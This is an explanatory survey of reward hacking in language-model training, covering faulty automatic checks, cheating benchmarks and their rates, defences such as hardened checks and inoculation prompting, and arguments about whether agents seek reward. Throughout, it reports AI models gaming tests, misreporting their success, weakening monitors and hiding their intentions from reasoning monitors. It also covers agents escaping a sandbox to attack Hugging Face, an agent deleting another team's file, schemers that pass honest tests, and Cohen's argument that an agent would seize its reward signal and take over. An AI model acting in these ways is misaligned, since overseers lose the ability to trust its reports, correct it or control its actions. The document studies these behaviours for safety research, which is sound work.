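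The feasibility network therefore has to be accurate about targets that nobody has seen reached. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* warns that poor training can make the network's estimates delusional, and that more training of the same kind will not correct them. For example, a network trained only on targets that the agent eventually reached would have no impossible targets in its training data. Including generated targets that the agent failed to reach would help, much as VICE adds the policy's own states to the failures. However, an agent may also fail to reach a possible target because it lacks the skill.

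## Coding and computer tasks judged by automatic checks

A program can judge some tasks without a human or a learned detector, by comparing an answer with a known result or by running code and checking what it does. Developers now train language models on large numbers of these tasks. The model typically writes several answers to the same problem, a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing answer is 0.75 above it and a failing one is 0.25 below.

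### A check that compares only two digits

Training a model with rewards from automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) tested what happens when the check is incomplete. A small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. An answer was correct only if all the digits were right, but the check compared only the last two. Each prompt also included a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so the model could pass by copying it.

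The researchers first trained the model to imitate a mixture of answers, of which 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent were wrong but passed the check, and 40 per cent failed it. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. On test prompts, 99.4 per cent of the trained model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, while the share of correct answers is

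p(1 − q)

If the share of answers that pass the check rises from 60 to 80 per cent, while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the reward goes up by a third but correct answers fall from 30 to 24 per cent of the total.

Whether q rises depends partly on what the model does before training. Suppose a model has only three possible answers (one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected) and training can adjust the score of each separately. The general formula of Moya and colleagues then reduces to

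rate of change of log(q / (1 − q)) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

This is positive when q is above one half. The more common of the two accepted answers collects more reward and so becomes even more common. In a real network the answers share parameters, so training that makes correct answers more likely can also make wrong ones more likely, which shifts the threshold from one half. In simulations with much simpler learners, correctness rose throughout when 10 per cent of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30 per cent were wrong, and fell throughout when half were.

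Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor cannot detect the problem from the training record if its only information about correctness comes from the check. As in the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues, the check gives the same rewards, and training leaves the same record, whether every accepted answer is correct or most are wrong. A person who reads the answers and knows the rules can tell the difference.

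The remedy in the experiment was to audit accepted answers to find out whether they were correct. The training algorithm pushes the model away from the errors that audits find, but first removes any part of that push that would slow the rise in acceptance. Any fall in accepted errors then has to come with an equal rise in correct answers. The model reached 97.2 per cent correctness when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2 per cent when a random quarter were audited.

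These audits never made mistakes, and checking a quarter of all accepted answers would require a great many audits in a large training run. The researchers had also taught the model to cheat before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a cheat the model already knows but doesn't measure how often a model would discover one.

### When "the tests pass" replaces "the program works"

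Ordinary software tests have the same weakness as the digit check. A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a function should convert dates from one calendar to another, and the test suite tries three dates. A program that stores only those three answers passes every test but fails on all other dates. In training, it earns the same reward as a working converter and may be much easier to write. Passing the tests is a proxy state, and the test suite is the success detector.

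Faulty tests are common even in well-known collections. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, cite a finding by Rajan that 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, have tests that accept an incorrect solution. Moya and colleagues describe a similar result by Helff and others outside programming, in which models that should have inferred a general rule from labelled examples often just listed each example's label. The check accepted these lists because it tested only whether the labels were correct.

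Agents that work on a computer may also be able to pass a check by looking up a published solution or changing the files that the check relies on. The first exploits a misspecified reward and the second is reward tampering, but the record of passed tests looks the same for both.

### Rates of cheating and what they count

Published cheating rates range from zero to over 90%, partly because researchers use different tasks and calculate rates from different totals. The following tests don't train the models, so they measure cheating on a task rather than reward hacking in the strict sense.

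*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces results that METR published in June 2025. With METR's original prompt, the agent cheated in 80 per cent of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 per cent. Asking the agent not to "reward hack" lowered it to 70 per cent, as did a longer prompt saying that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease. When the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95 per cent. The table does not give the number of runs, but every figure is a multiple of five, so each could rest on as few as 20 runs. The difference between 70 and 80 per cent would then be two runs.

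*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks in which the tests contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a list in ascending order while a test expects descending order. An agent can pass only by breaking the specification, so its pass rate is its cheating rate, and no judge is needed to decide which solutions are cheats. But the design depends on clear instructions, because a programmer who finds the contradiction might reasonably conclude that the test is right and the specification is out of date.

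Anthropic has used impossible tasks in its evaluations. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of these tasks on which two models cheated, with and without a prompt discouraging cheating.

| Impossible tasks | Model | No warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
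| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The warning helped the newer model considerably. It helped Opus 4.6 a little on coding, but on the interface tasks the model's rate was higher with the warning than without it.

METR also found high rates of cheating in 2026. According to Rogero, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

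Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. This count doesn't measure how often each model cheated, because a single instance was enough for a model to be included.

In June, the coding-software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. The share of all runs would be lower, since some failed. On another coding benchmark, *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* counted all solutions, including failed ones, and found that on average 30 per cent of a model's solutions were cheats. GPT-5 judged the solutions by majority vote over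 several tries, and the researchers checked hundreds of its judgements by hand.

Models take shortcuts less often when the tasks can be done honestly and the shortcuts are less inviting. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to skip steps. The models took these shortcuts at rates ranging from 0 to 13.9 per cent. The research organisation Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that misreported their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, with flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2 per cent of the sessions.

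### The December 2026 results

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported on 6 December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The result appears to come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public benchmarks that the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched that week. Its cheating benchmark measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

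Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
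| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This was as much carelessness as an attempt to score well. Such cases belong in a test of how agents behave at work, but including them means that Gray Swan's percentages are not comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*.

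The result is mainly a comparison between companies, but it offers some evidence of change over time. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, compared with 14.1 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 5. The uncertainty is considerable, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. METR's June finding on GPT-5.6 Sol also contrasts sharply with the 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, but the two figures come from different tests. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself and also sells private ones to AI developers.

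### Whether more capable models cheat more

Cursor found that cheating was far more common among newer and more sophisticated models, except OpenAI's GPT models. According to Rogero, *ImpossibleBench* found the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. But *SpecBench* found less cheating among stronger coding agents. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview also cheated less on impossible coding problems than any of the company's earlier models.

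Some of the disagreement would arise even if nothing about the models' honesty differed. Let h be the chance that an agent completes a task properly, f the chance that it finds a loophole if it can't, and t the chance that it uses a loophole it has found. Its cheating rate is then

(1 − h) · f · t

Suppose a weaker and a stronger agent both use 90 per cent of the loopholes they find. The weaker agent finds a loophole 20 per cent of the time and the stronger one 60 per cent. Without using a loophole, the weaker agent solves 50 per cent of ordinary tasks and 10 per cent of harder ones, while the stronger agent solves 90 per cent and 30 per cent.

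| Invented agent | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Stronger | 5% | 38% | 54% |

The stronger agent cheats less on ordinary tasks and much more on the others. Real agents don't always try the honest route first, so the formula leaves out some cheating. But it fits Thaman's finding that models that did not cheat on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

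The remaining factor, t, depends on training. Thaman associates reinforcement learning after a model's initial training with higher rates of cheating. Developers can also train models not to use the loopholes they find. The GPT and Claude exceptions suggest that a developer's methods matter at least as much as capability. Comparing two models therefore requires knowing how hard the tasks were for each.

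### Two readings of a falling count

When researchers detect fewer cheats, the models may be cheating less or cheating in ways the researchers miss. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and a monitor catches 80 of those cheats. The developer then trains the agent until the monitor catches none. That result doesn't show whether training removed the 80 cheats, leaving 20, or replaced them with cheats the monitor misses, leaving 100.

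Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose work Rogero summarises, found that including such a monitor in the training reward can lead a model to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while it continues to cheat. Even without that pressure, the reasoning does not always reveal cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, 28 per cent of cheating episodes included no explicit rationale.

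Researchers also can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. UK AISI, which tested the five models, found that they did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Models that did acknowledge an action often described it as allowed. UK AISI thinks some of the models may have misunderstood the rules, so a model that denies cheating may not be lying.

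*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems: tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge that examined the work itself, and a program that detected changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Ambiguous cases remain difficult, and if a model were trained to avoid obvious cheating, most of its remaining cheating would be ambiguous.

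A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In March 2026, Anthropic described runs in which Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers, successfully in two cases and unsuccessfully in sixteen. A model that can identify a benchmark could also use that knowledge to behave better than it otherwise would. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model can still recognise that a scenario looks like a test. Impossible tasks reduce the number of missed cheats, because every pass counts as a cheat, but models may recognise these tasks too.

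The low rates in Gray Swan's results are probably largely real, since a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent on the same scenarios would be hard to explain by missed cheats alone. Auditing a random sample of the runs that passed as honest would strengthen the case for a real decline.

### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding problems may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in coding environments whose checks could be cheated. In the main runs they kept only problems that were hard for the model to solve honestly, which made it learn to cheat sooner, though the effect did not depend on this selection. They tested the models at different points in training with simple chat questions, scenarios in which an agent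 could misbehave, and a realistic coding job in which the models could sabotage the work.

According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Two ordinary Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misconduct in the same tests. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only the chats would have thought the problem was solved.

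Training a model on mild cheating can lead it to cheat in more serious ways. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of cheating that did little harm, and found that they then cheated more on tasks where doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. Without such training, several current models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, cheated on fewer than 10 per cent of those harmful tasks. The post concludes that rewarding one kind of cheating may encourage others and possibly cause wider misconduct.

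Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* that Anthropic reported in August 2026 that environments vulnerable to cheating contribute disproportionately to misconduct in its models. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what the training data was teaching its models.

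Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

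On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2 per cent of the others did. Developers who catch a cheat therefore also need to remove it from anything other agents can read.

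### Searching a check for faults before training

Developers can look for faults in a check before any model trains on it. Arunkumar and colleagues studied how well such an inspection predicts what will go wrong. Their models had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. Only 124,416 requests were possible, so the researchers could compute the right reasons exactly and compare them with the rewards from checks they had deliberately degraded.

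A check's *selection error* is the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations above the better one. Measuring it requires no training. A check that tested only whether the explanation named the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. A check that tested whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision had an error of 0.208, because it did not penalize explanations that also cited irrelevant features.

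With the second check, the model learned to cite too many features. Its score from the check reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The check that covered only the decision gave every answer full marks almost immediately. No answer then scored above its group's average, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871.

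In all ten repeat runs, the check that ignored irrelevant features led to a lower true score than the exact reward, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The size of the difference did not replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues used small models and one narrow task, and their measurement requires a set of explanations whose true quality is known, which nobody has for most programming tasks.

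A more practical approach is to search for known kinds of fault. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past incidents into eight recurring flaws, turned those flaws into a checklist for designers, and built a tool called BenchJack to audit benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 computer tasks. The models found ways to cheat on 409 of them, or 22 per cent. In one widely used benchmark, they could cheat on 47 of 89 tasks. Because the models were told to look for shortcuts, these figures do not estimate how often agents would cheat unprompted.

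### Hardened checks

Zeng and colleagues automated the repair of faulty checks. They first moved each check into a separate environment that the agent could not modify and that received only the files needed for grading. One model then attacked the check, and another repaired any fault the attack exposed. Before accepting a repair, the system confirmed that known honest solutions still passed and that a fresh agent could still solve the task. This cycle ran up to 15 times.

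The attacking and repairing models were weaker than those in the final test, to imitate a developer preparing for future models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, as a share of attempts.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original check | Separate environment | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Successful cheats, no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
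| Successful cheats, with hints from published cases | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Successful cheats, with the check's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most of the published cheats. Repeated repairs mattered more against an agent that could read the check's code, but that agent still cheated successfully in most attempts. Testing each repair was also necessary because some repairs rejected good work. Without these tests, slightly fewer cheats succeeded, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2 per cent.

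Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work. Hardened checks should make rewards more accurate, but the remaining loopholes could matter more in training than one would expect from the percentages. An agent that finds a loophole will be rewarded for it repeatedly, as happened with the errors that the check accepted in the digit experiment. Separating the check from the model would not have helped in that experiment, because the model never tampered with it.

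When one route is blocked, an agent may also look for another. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on a code-hosting site, their agents tried to get around the block. The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to find ways to cheat on the test. Rogero reports that days earlier OpenAI had discovered the agents misusing an internal system, removed their access, repaired the faults and continued training. The agents then found another way to use the same system.

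### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success limiting the spread of misconduct with *inoculation prompting*, which does not try to stop the cheating itself. During training, the instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable. A model that earns a reward by cheating on a coding task is then rewarded for following its instructions, whereas it would be rewarded for disobeying them if they had called for an honest solution. The hope is that a model trained with the permissive instructions will behave honestly when told to.

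The method also lets developers see where their checks are faulty, since the model has less incentive to conceal a cheat. But researchers don't have a good understanding of why it works, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only as one defence among several. Rogero cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026) on the method's gaps. They found that common remedies can leave misconduct that disappears from ordinary tests but returns when a particular cue is present.

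Permission to cheat in the training prompt may become such a cue. A model that has learned to cheat when told that only the tests matter could also cheat whenever a user says something similar, as users often do. In the first round, a third of Vaid's agents cheated after being told that passing the visible tests was enough. Many programmers would write a similar instruction without meaning to permit cheating.

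## Whether trained agents pursue the reward itself

An agent that edits a test file so that its program passes may have picked up a habit of editing test files, or it may be aiming for passing tests. It may also be *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions because of what it believes the grader will reward. As long as the tests determine the reward, all three kinds of agent make the same edit, but their behavior differs when the grader changes. If told that a person will read the code instead, a reward-seeking agent would write what it expected the reader to like, while an agent with the habit would go on editing test files.

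### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent that learns its goal from a reward signal has reason to take control of the signal. Their main example assumes away the difficulty of specifying a goal by supposing that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

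The agent has to work out whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every past reward equally well, so even a million such rewards would leave their relative odds unchanged.

Suppose a camera reads the number displayed on a box, and the agent receives that reading as its reward. The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a paper marked 1 in front of the lens while the box shows 0.3. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. No observation can refute the camera hypothesis in the same way, because every number reaches the agent through the camera. As Cohen and colleagues put it, the agent can't separate the message from its referent. An agent that maximises reward will then try to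 control what the camera sees. Ring and Orseau's delusion box also lets an agent control its own observations, but here the agent discovers that option by experiment.

### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points in each game and test the guess. The main objection is that much skilled behaviour doesn't require such a guess. The CoinRun agent could dodge enemies even though it never observed its reward. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, but thinks an agent that can't revise its idea of the goal will be less capable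 in general.

The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty and seek information when the expected benefit justifies it. Designers can build agents that don't plan this way. For example, Cohen's pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. If the agent has never covered a camera, some hypothesis will predict a low reward for doing so, and the agent will prefer something familiar.

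The argument requires that the camera hypothesis not start out vastly less plausible than the box hypothesis. This condition probably fails for a chess program, because "winning earns reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and some way of influencing that computer by moving pawns. A designer might try to create the same bias by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to declare those rewards void. But the camera hypothesis would survive in a slightly longer form: reward is what the camera records unless someone presses the button. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications could rule it out.

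The experiment must be cheap, and this depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, a test costs one step's reward, and an agent that confirms the camera hypothesis can then collect 1 at every remaining step. If it gives that hypothesis a probability p and has N steps left, the test is worth running when

0.4 · p · (N − 1) > 0.6

With p at 1 per cent, the agent needs more than 151 steps. With p at one in a billion, as it might be for the chess program, it needs about 1.5 billion. An agent that maximizes only its next five rewards would need p above 37.5 per cent. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave the way he fears.

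For the argument to hold, the agent must also be able to gain lasting control of the reward signal. Cohen thinks this would mean taking over the world, since people would switch the agent off after any lesser interference. To prevent this, he suggests sealing the agent in a room with the operator who gives its rewards, letting it produce only text, and ending the episode before the door opens. He also doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over. The argument is therefore hard to test on such agents, because they would have reason to leave the signal alone even if they wanted to control it.

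Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent must be able to defeat the people trying to stop it, who might have other capable agents on their side. Cohen replies that those agents would also want to secure their own rewards, so they could accept an offer to share control. But this reply assumes that these agents seek reward, which is the point in dispute.

If all six assumptions hold, the agent never finishes protecting the camera, because it can always reduce the remaining risk a little further. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version of the argument published in The Conversation, concludes that people would have to compete with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth".

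The argument also depends on what the agent maximises. Everitt and colleagues used their current-reward-function agents to show that a designer can remove some incentives to tamper by changing the objective, without making the agent less capable. Cohen worries about agents that treat an observation as evidence of their goal.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the inference that an agent trained by reward must want reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He expects deep reinforcement learning to produce agents that mainly want things other than reward.

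He starts from the fact that an algorithm such as REINFORCE uses reward to adjust the network, which need never observe the reward. In his words, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the agent. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations active at those moments, which concern rubbish, bins and arm movements. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will use its existing values to judge whether to press it. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and make it less interested in rubbish, so it decides not to press it.

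This works only if training has already made the robot care about rubbish. Turner argues that selection for high reward need not favour agents that aim at reward, because it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object, selection favours wanting the goal or red things as much as wanting reward. Like Langosco and colleagues, he points to evolution, which did not produce people who mainly pursue genetic fitness.

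Cohen told Hear This Idea that evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and acts only on lives actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for human motives to have adapted to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks in advance and correct any policy that neglected them. This is a good answer for algorithms that train on simulated situations, but REINFORCE does not train on them.

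Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy don't settle whether trained agents pursue the reward itself, either. They generally require the agent to keep trying every action, and Turner points out that a real agent won't, just as a person doesn't have to try every drug. If an agent would tamper with its reward in one episode in a billion, a training run of a million episodes has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including any tampering to reinforce.

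In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Even with these methods, the policy may learn to track reward. For example, a network might choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward. If the network has no memory, it learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A network with memory that receives its past rewards as input, and trains on many such switches, can learn to change levers after a few failures, even with its parameters frozen. The training algorithm is the same in both cases. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues ignored its penalties, but it had never needed to use them in training.

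Some of the disagreement is about wording. Turner would say that a program wants to win at chess, and Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes from winning, but both would predict the same moves. They do disagree about agents that must learn during a task what counts as success. Cohen doubts that such an agent could be far better than people at earning reward without trying to earn it.

### Turner's revisions and his test

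Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He argued then that an agent would acquire other values before it knew what reward was, much as children love their friends before they hear of dopamine. But language models have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early and training can strengthen them. That text also includes many stories about intelligent machines that pursue reward, and the models may imitate those machines. Developers have also found it easier than he expected to give models the priorities they choose, so he thinks they could easily make reward one of those priorities.

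He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser by itself, and he doesn't accept that cheating on tests refutes him. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to satisfy a specification, which is different from wanting the reward. He also doesn't accept statements like "to get higher reward, I should do this" as proof. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training data, or treating reward as a means to something else.

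Turner has said what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in over 70 per cent of cases across varied tasks.
2. The behaviour came from standard training, with no instruction to maximise reward and no examples of doing so.
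3. The system tries to influence the signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

His second prediction is about where the behaviour would come from. Refuting it would also require evidence that reinforcement learning, rather than stories about AI, caused the behaviour. Researchers could get such evidence by, for instance, reproducing the behaviour in a model that was never trained on those stories.

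The third condition is strict. An agent that always did what it expected the grader to like, and never tampered with the grader, would be a reward-seeker in the sense used here but would not count as evidence against his claim.

The best-known experiment on tampering supports Turner's view. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tried to lead a version of Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is strong evidence that these models had no general drive to seize their reward, but weaker evidence about what further training would do, because at the same rate a million training episodes would include about 240 cases for the algorithm to reinforce. Turner notes that the experiment tests only tampering, not whether a model chooses ordinary actions because they will be rewarded.

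### Which motives training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts the competing predictions into one framework. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence during training to the extent that the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it. One can estimate how strongly training will favor a motive by working out what an agent with that motive would do in training and whether those actions would increase the motive's influence on the finished model.

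Suppose a coding agent pursues a large number in the log file that records its rewards. If the easiest way to get one is to pass the tests, training will strengthen this goal, because passing also raises the reward that the algorithm uses. If the agent can edit the log directly, it can raise the number without raising the reward used in training, so the edit doesn't strengthen the goal. Whether training strengthens the goal therefore depends on what the agent is able to do.

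When the reward is flawed, wanting what the developer wants is not the best-rewarded motive. An agent that refuses to satisfy a faulty test earns less than one that satisfies it. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected or want something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers belong here, as do agents that want influence over how the deployed model behaves.
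- *Schemers* want something that being selected would help them get, such as long-term power, and earn reward as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering users in chats, that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

Agents with different goals can behave identically in training. One way to tell them apart is an *honest test*, in which developers credibly offer high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

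| Motive | A faulty test in training | An honest test | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer wants | Leaves it failing | Declines | Continues as intended |
| Reward | Satisfies it | Accepts | Probably acts as if still in training |
| Influence after deployment | Satisfies it | Declines, to avoid being found out | Tries to remain deployed |
| Long-term power | Satisfies it | Probably declines | Looks for chances to gain power |
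| A patchwork | Satisfies it | Depends on the patches | Depends on the patches |

Selection by reward doesn't favor one motive over another when both earn the same reward, so the outcome also depends on which motives a network learns easily. A single general motive may take fewer parameters than a long list of habits, but habits are quicker to apply because the agent need not reason about what will be rewarded. Many different goals could lead to scheming, since almost any long-term goal would give an agent reason to play along during training.

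Varied training may favour general motives. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no habit suited to it, but may know what would be rewarded there. If it acts on that knowledge, training strengthens whatever made it do so. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022, noting that solving mazes and writing sonnets could both reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task reinforced only its own narrow skills. But Mallen and Shlegeris also think it plausible that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one habit for each kind might be enough.

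Developers also select among models, and if they run honest tests and discard the models that accept the offered reward, they remove reward-seekers but may keep schemers, which have a reason to pass the tests.

This account supports Turner's claim that selection for reward doesn't single out agents that want reward. But it still allows for agents that do, and it doesn't estimate how likely they are. It works badly if early accidents strongly affect the outcome, as when an agent gets caught trying a trick once and never tries a subtler version that would have earned reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) concedes a larger omission, which is that an AI may change its own motives by reflecting on them. Such reflection might turn out to be the main influence on what the AI wants.

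### How to measure reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model's reasoning seems to show reward-seeking clearly. A user asked a training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, but it is a single selected example, and a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

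In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper by the same team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Telling the model in its prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well, since it may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. One model in their trials chose the users' preference over the grader's because, it reasoned, graders would reward that choice. So they change the belief by further training:

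1. They pick a choice of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression, called a comprehension, or with a loop.
2. They describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and some other party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops.
3. A language model expands the description into thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. These cover only what each party prefers. If they showed AI models writing comprehensions, the model under test might just imitate them.
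4. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate when the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops) − (rate when users want comprehensions and the grader wants loops)

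If the rates are 80 and 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that writes comprehensions 95 per cent of the time regardless of its beliefs has a gap of zero, and one that follows users' preferences over the grader's has a negative gap.

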